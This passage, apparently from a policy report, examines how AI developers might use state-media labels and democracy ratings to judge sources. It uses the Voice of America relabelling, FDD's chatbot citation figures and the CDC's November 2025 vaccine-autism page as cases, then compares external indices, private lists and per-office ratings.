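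The Monitor's own profile of Al Jazeera supports both views. The network reports aggressively on other governments but hardly at all on Qatar's rulers. A 2021 academic study found that unwritten guidelines kept the Arabic service in line with Qatari preferences, while the English service had developed guidelines to protect its independence. A single label for the whole network hides both differences. It is a useful warning about a report on Qatar's emir, but a much less useful one about an English report on an election in Kenya.

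This one decision may also account for much of FDD's main result. Siskind's two percentages, 57 for any state-aligned source and 52 for Al Jazeera, probably don't have the same base. She counts 228 citations of Al Jazeera and lists 171 prompts, so if all three chatbots answered every prompt, there were

171 × 3 = 513 responses.

Fifty-two per cent of 513 is about 267, which is more than the 228 citations. The 52 per cent is therefore more likely to be the share of questions on which at least one chatbot cited Al Jazeera. No more than 228 responses can have cited it. About 292 responses (57 per cent of 513) cited some state-aligned source, so at least

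292 − 228 = 64 responses

cited a listed source other than Al Jazeera. That is about 12 per cent of all responses. Without Al Jazeera on the list, the headline figure would fall somewhere between 12 and 57 per cent. It would stay at 57 only if every response that cited Al Jazeera also cited another listed source. If the 57 per cent is itself a share of questions, the lower limit drops to 5. FDD has put its data online, so anyone can work out the exact figure.

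It is hard to tell why Voice of America is not on FDD's list. FDD's experts may have judged it independent, or the chatbots may not have cited it, since the administration had cut most of its output months before FDD collected its data.

### The relabelling of Voice of America

Until 2024, State Media Monitor classed the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), the federal agency that runs Voice of America, as Independent State-Funded and State-Managed. Even then, people doubted its independence. Victoria University of Wellington's *Trump silences the Voice of America* (2025) notes that the agency's outlets had to carry government-mandated editorials, but that editorial safeguards set the outlets apart from state-controlled media.

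In March 2025 President Trump ordered the agency cut to the minimum the law requires. That June Kari Lake, the adviser who carried out the cuts, said she wanted the agency to tell America's story in a way "aligned with America's foreign policy" (Taipei Times, 2025). State Media Monitor moved the agency to its State-Controlled category that year, citing management purges, frozen funds and direct control by the administration.

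Purges and frozen funds are evidence about governance and money, but the State-Controlled level also requires control of the editorial line. Much of the evidence for that came after the Monitor changed the label. The updated text of State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) cites a January 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR that the executive overseeing Voice of America's Persian service had urged editors not to book guests who might criticise Trump. In March 2026 four Voice of America journalists sued, alleging that managers made it publish White House talking points nearly word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. A critic could fairly say that the Monitor changed the label before it had strong evidence of editorial control. The Monitor could answer that its method accepts officials' public statements about an outlet's role,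 and that Lake had made one.

The new label had a large effect on research that used it. The United States has more English-language state-media pages than any other country in Li and colleagues' dataset, at 15.7 million. With the 2024 labels, all of them would have counted as independent. With the 2025 labels, 58.3 per cent count as controlled:

15.7 million × 0.583 ≈ 9.2 million pages.

That is nearly 12 per cent of the 79 million English pages in the dataset. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 labels to every year, so a 2013 Voice of America article counts as controlled because of what the administration did in 2025.

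The main finding holds with either set of labels. Between 2013 and 2025, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages in English crawls rose by 54 percentage points with the 2025 labels (from 39 to 93 per cent) and by 49 with the 2022 labels (from 33 to 82). The American agency may not account for the whole gap between the two series, because other outlets' labels also changed between 2022 and 2025.

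A more serious problem is that Li and colleagues' table puts Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia under the agency's State-Controlled label. The Monitor's updated profile applies that label only to the two broadcasters the government runs directly, Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. The others are separate non-profit corporations that receive grants from the agency, and the Monitor says they need individual assessments. Radio Free Asia's Uyghur journalists did some of the earliest reporting on the Xinjiang camps. A developer who deleted everything marked "controlled" in this dataset could remove their work along with Xinhua's denials.

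The ratings also share evidence. State Media Monitor's updated profile, *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)*, cites RSF's 2026 ranking of the United States, the country's lowest ever, among its reasons for keeping the agency at State-Controlled. An older version records that RSF had cited the cuts at the agency. RSF has also joined the journalists' lawsuit against the agency. A developer who treated the ranking and the label as independent opinions would count some of the same evidence twice.

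### When a government changes

Country ratings also need updating as events unfold. V-Dem's March 2026 report, covering developments through 2025, moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy. The country had been a liberal democracy for more than 50 years, according to Democracy Without Borders' *V-Dem report finds global democracy is back at 1978 levels*. V-Dem still places it above both kinds of autocracy, though Abramsky (2026) covered the news under the title *The Rapid and “Unprecedented” Collapse of American Democracy*. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* explains that V-Dem still regards American elections as free and fair.

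The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, and the change offers a test of whether such a rating predicts how reliable a particular office is. On the new page, the CDC argues that studies haven't ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself. The old statement that vaccines do not cause autism remained as a heading, with an asterisk and a note that it was kept because of an agreement with the chairman of the Senate's health committee.

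The CDC's new text sets a standard that no medicine could meet, since no study can rule out every possible effect. The evidence against a link between vaccines and autism is strong. A 2019 Danish study of about 657,000 children found no more autism among those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine than among those who hadn't. A model that stated the CDC's new position as fact would mislead parents.

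When the CDC changed the page, V-Dem's latest report still classed the United States as a liberal democracy, so the rating would have given the model no warning. A developer who discounted only autocracies would have trusted the agency both before and after V-Dem downgraded the country in March 2026. A developer who trusted only liberal democracies would have stopped trusting the CDC at the downgrade, four months after the page changed, and would have stopped trusting the National Hurricane Center the same day, although nothing about its forecasts had changed.

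The CDC's web page is only one case, and on average autocracies overstate growth and under-report epidemic deaths by more than democracies do. A regime rating is therefore a reasonable starting point for judging an office with no known record, but it should count for much less once there is evidence about the office itself. In the CDC's case, a politician had ordered the change, no new study had prompted it, and doctors' organisations objected at once. A model could have used all three facts without deciding whether America is authoritarian.

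The doctors' response also shows that a democracy rating helps predict whether experts can publicly correct their government. American paediatricians could contradict the government within days and keep their jobs, while in a closed autocracy the same page might have gone unanswered for years. But a model whose rule is to repeat the health agency would still give the agency's version after the doctors had corrected it.

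Ratings can lag in the other direction too. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom's *Hungary 2026* describes high risks to the press under a government that had left office by the time the report appeared, and says the situation may change significantly. A developer who used it as a current rating would judge the new government by its predecessor's conduct. Outlets can change just as fast. According to State Media Monitor's *State and Public Media in Europe in 2025*, Slovakia's public broadcaster fell to State-Controlled in 2024 after Robert Fico's party returned to power, while Poland's public broadcasters moved up after the 2023 election. Of the 14 organisations whose label changed in 2024, only two improved, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Government-controlled media dominates around the world, says new report* (2024).

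### Choices open to a developer

The simplest choice is to adopt an outside index, as Li and colleagues did for their dataset and Tilde did with European sanctions and Latvia's blocklist. A company that uses someone else's ratings can't easily exempt a government it wants as a customer, and outsiders can check whether it followed them. But it also inherits the index's mistakes. It should at least record the date of each label, so that it doesn't apply a 2025 judgement about Voice of America to a story from 2013. It should also check why a label changed before applying the change to the model.

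A company can instead keep its own list, as Siskind recommends. She wrote in March 2026 that no AI company had one. Social media companies have tried this. Meta, for example, began labelling state-controlled media on Facebook in 2020, using a definition it had drawn up with outside experts, and let outlets appeal the label.

Twitter started labelling "state-affiliated" outlets the same year and at first exempted the BBC and NPR because they were editorially independent. In April 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, it put the label on NPR, which got about 1 per cent of its budget directly from the federal government. It soon changed the wording to "government-funded", and NPR stopped posting. Later that month Twitter dropped such labels for all outlets, including RT and Xinhua. The owner of a private list can change it quickly, and in this case one bad decision led to the removal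 of justified labels too.

Customers can also put pressure on a company to change its list. Siskind notes that an executive order of July 2025 restricts American agencies to language models that don't favour "ideological dogmas". A company that adopted State Media Monitor's labels would tell users that the US government controls Voice of America while bidding for that government's contracts. FDD's list would avoid this problem because it doesn't include Voice of America. Companies clearly have an incentive to avoid such a label, though nobody has shown that one has changed a label for this reason.

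Rating each office on each subject would fit the evidence best. Such a list could mark the CDC down on vaccines and leave the hurricane forecasters alone. Wikipedia's editors already split some outlets' ratings by subject, as they do for Anadolu. The drawback is the amount of work. Ten offices in each of the United Nations' 193 member states, rated on seven types of claim, would need

193 × 10 × 7 = 13,510 ratings,

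and many would need review after every election or coup. A developer could reduce this by starting from a default for each type of claim and recording only the exceptions, such as an office that auditors have caught inventing figures or one whose numbers have held up for decades. No AI company appears to have published anything of the kind.

A company has to decide whether to publish the list it uses. FDD and State Media Monitor publish theirs, so readers can see that FDD's omits Voice of America. Publishing also lets an outlet see its label and appeal against it. But a government can adapt to a public list. It could move a newspaper to a new web address, or shift part of its subsidy into advertising contracts to get under a funding threshold. Governments that object to the list may also threaten the company's staff or block its products.

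Secrecy makes this kind of gaming harder, but it also prevents outsiders from spotting labels that were political favours or mistakes. A company that fears gaming could publish its criteria, each outlet's label, and the date and reason for every change, and keep secret only its methods for detecting copied sites.

Even without a list of authoritarian governments and outlets, a model that weighs every claim on its evidence would have to estimate how freely people in a country can contradict their government. It would base that estimate on its training text about the country. Claude missed Iran's Press TV when FDD asked it to pick out state-aligned outlets. A written list with the same gap would be easier to correct, because someone could read it and add Press TV.
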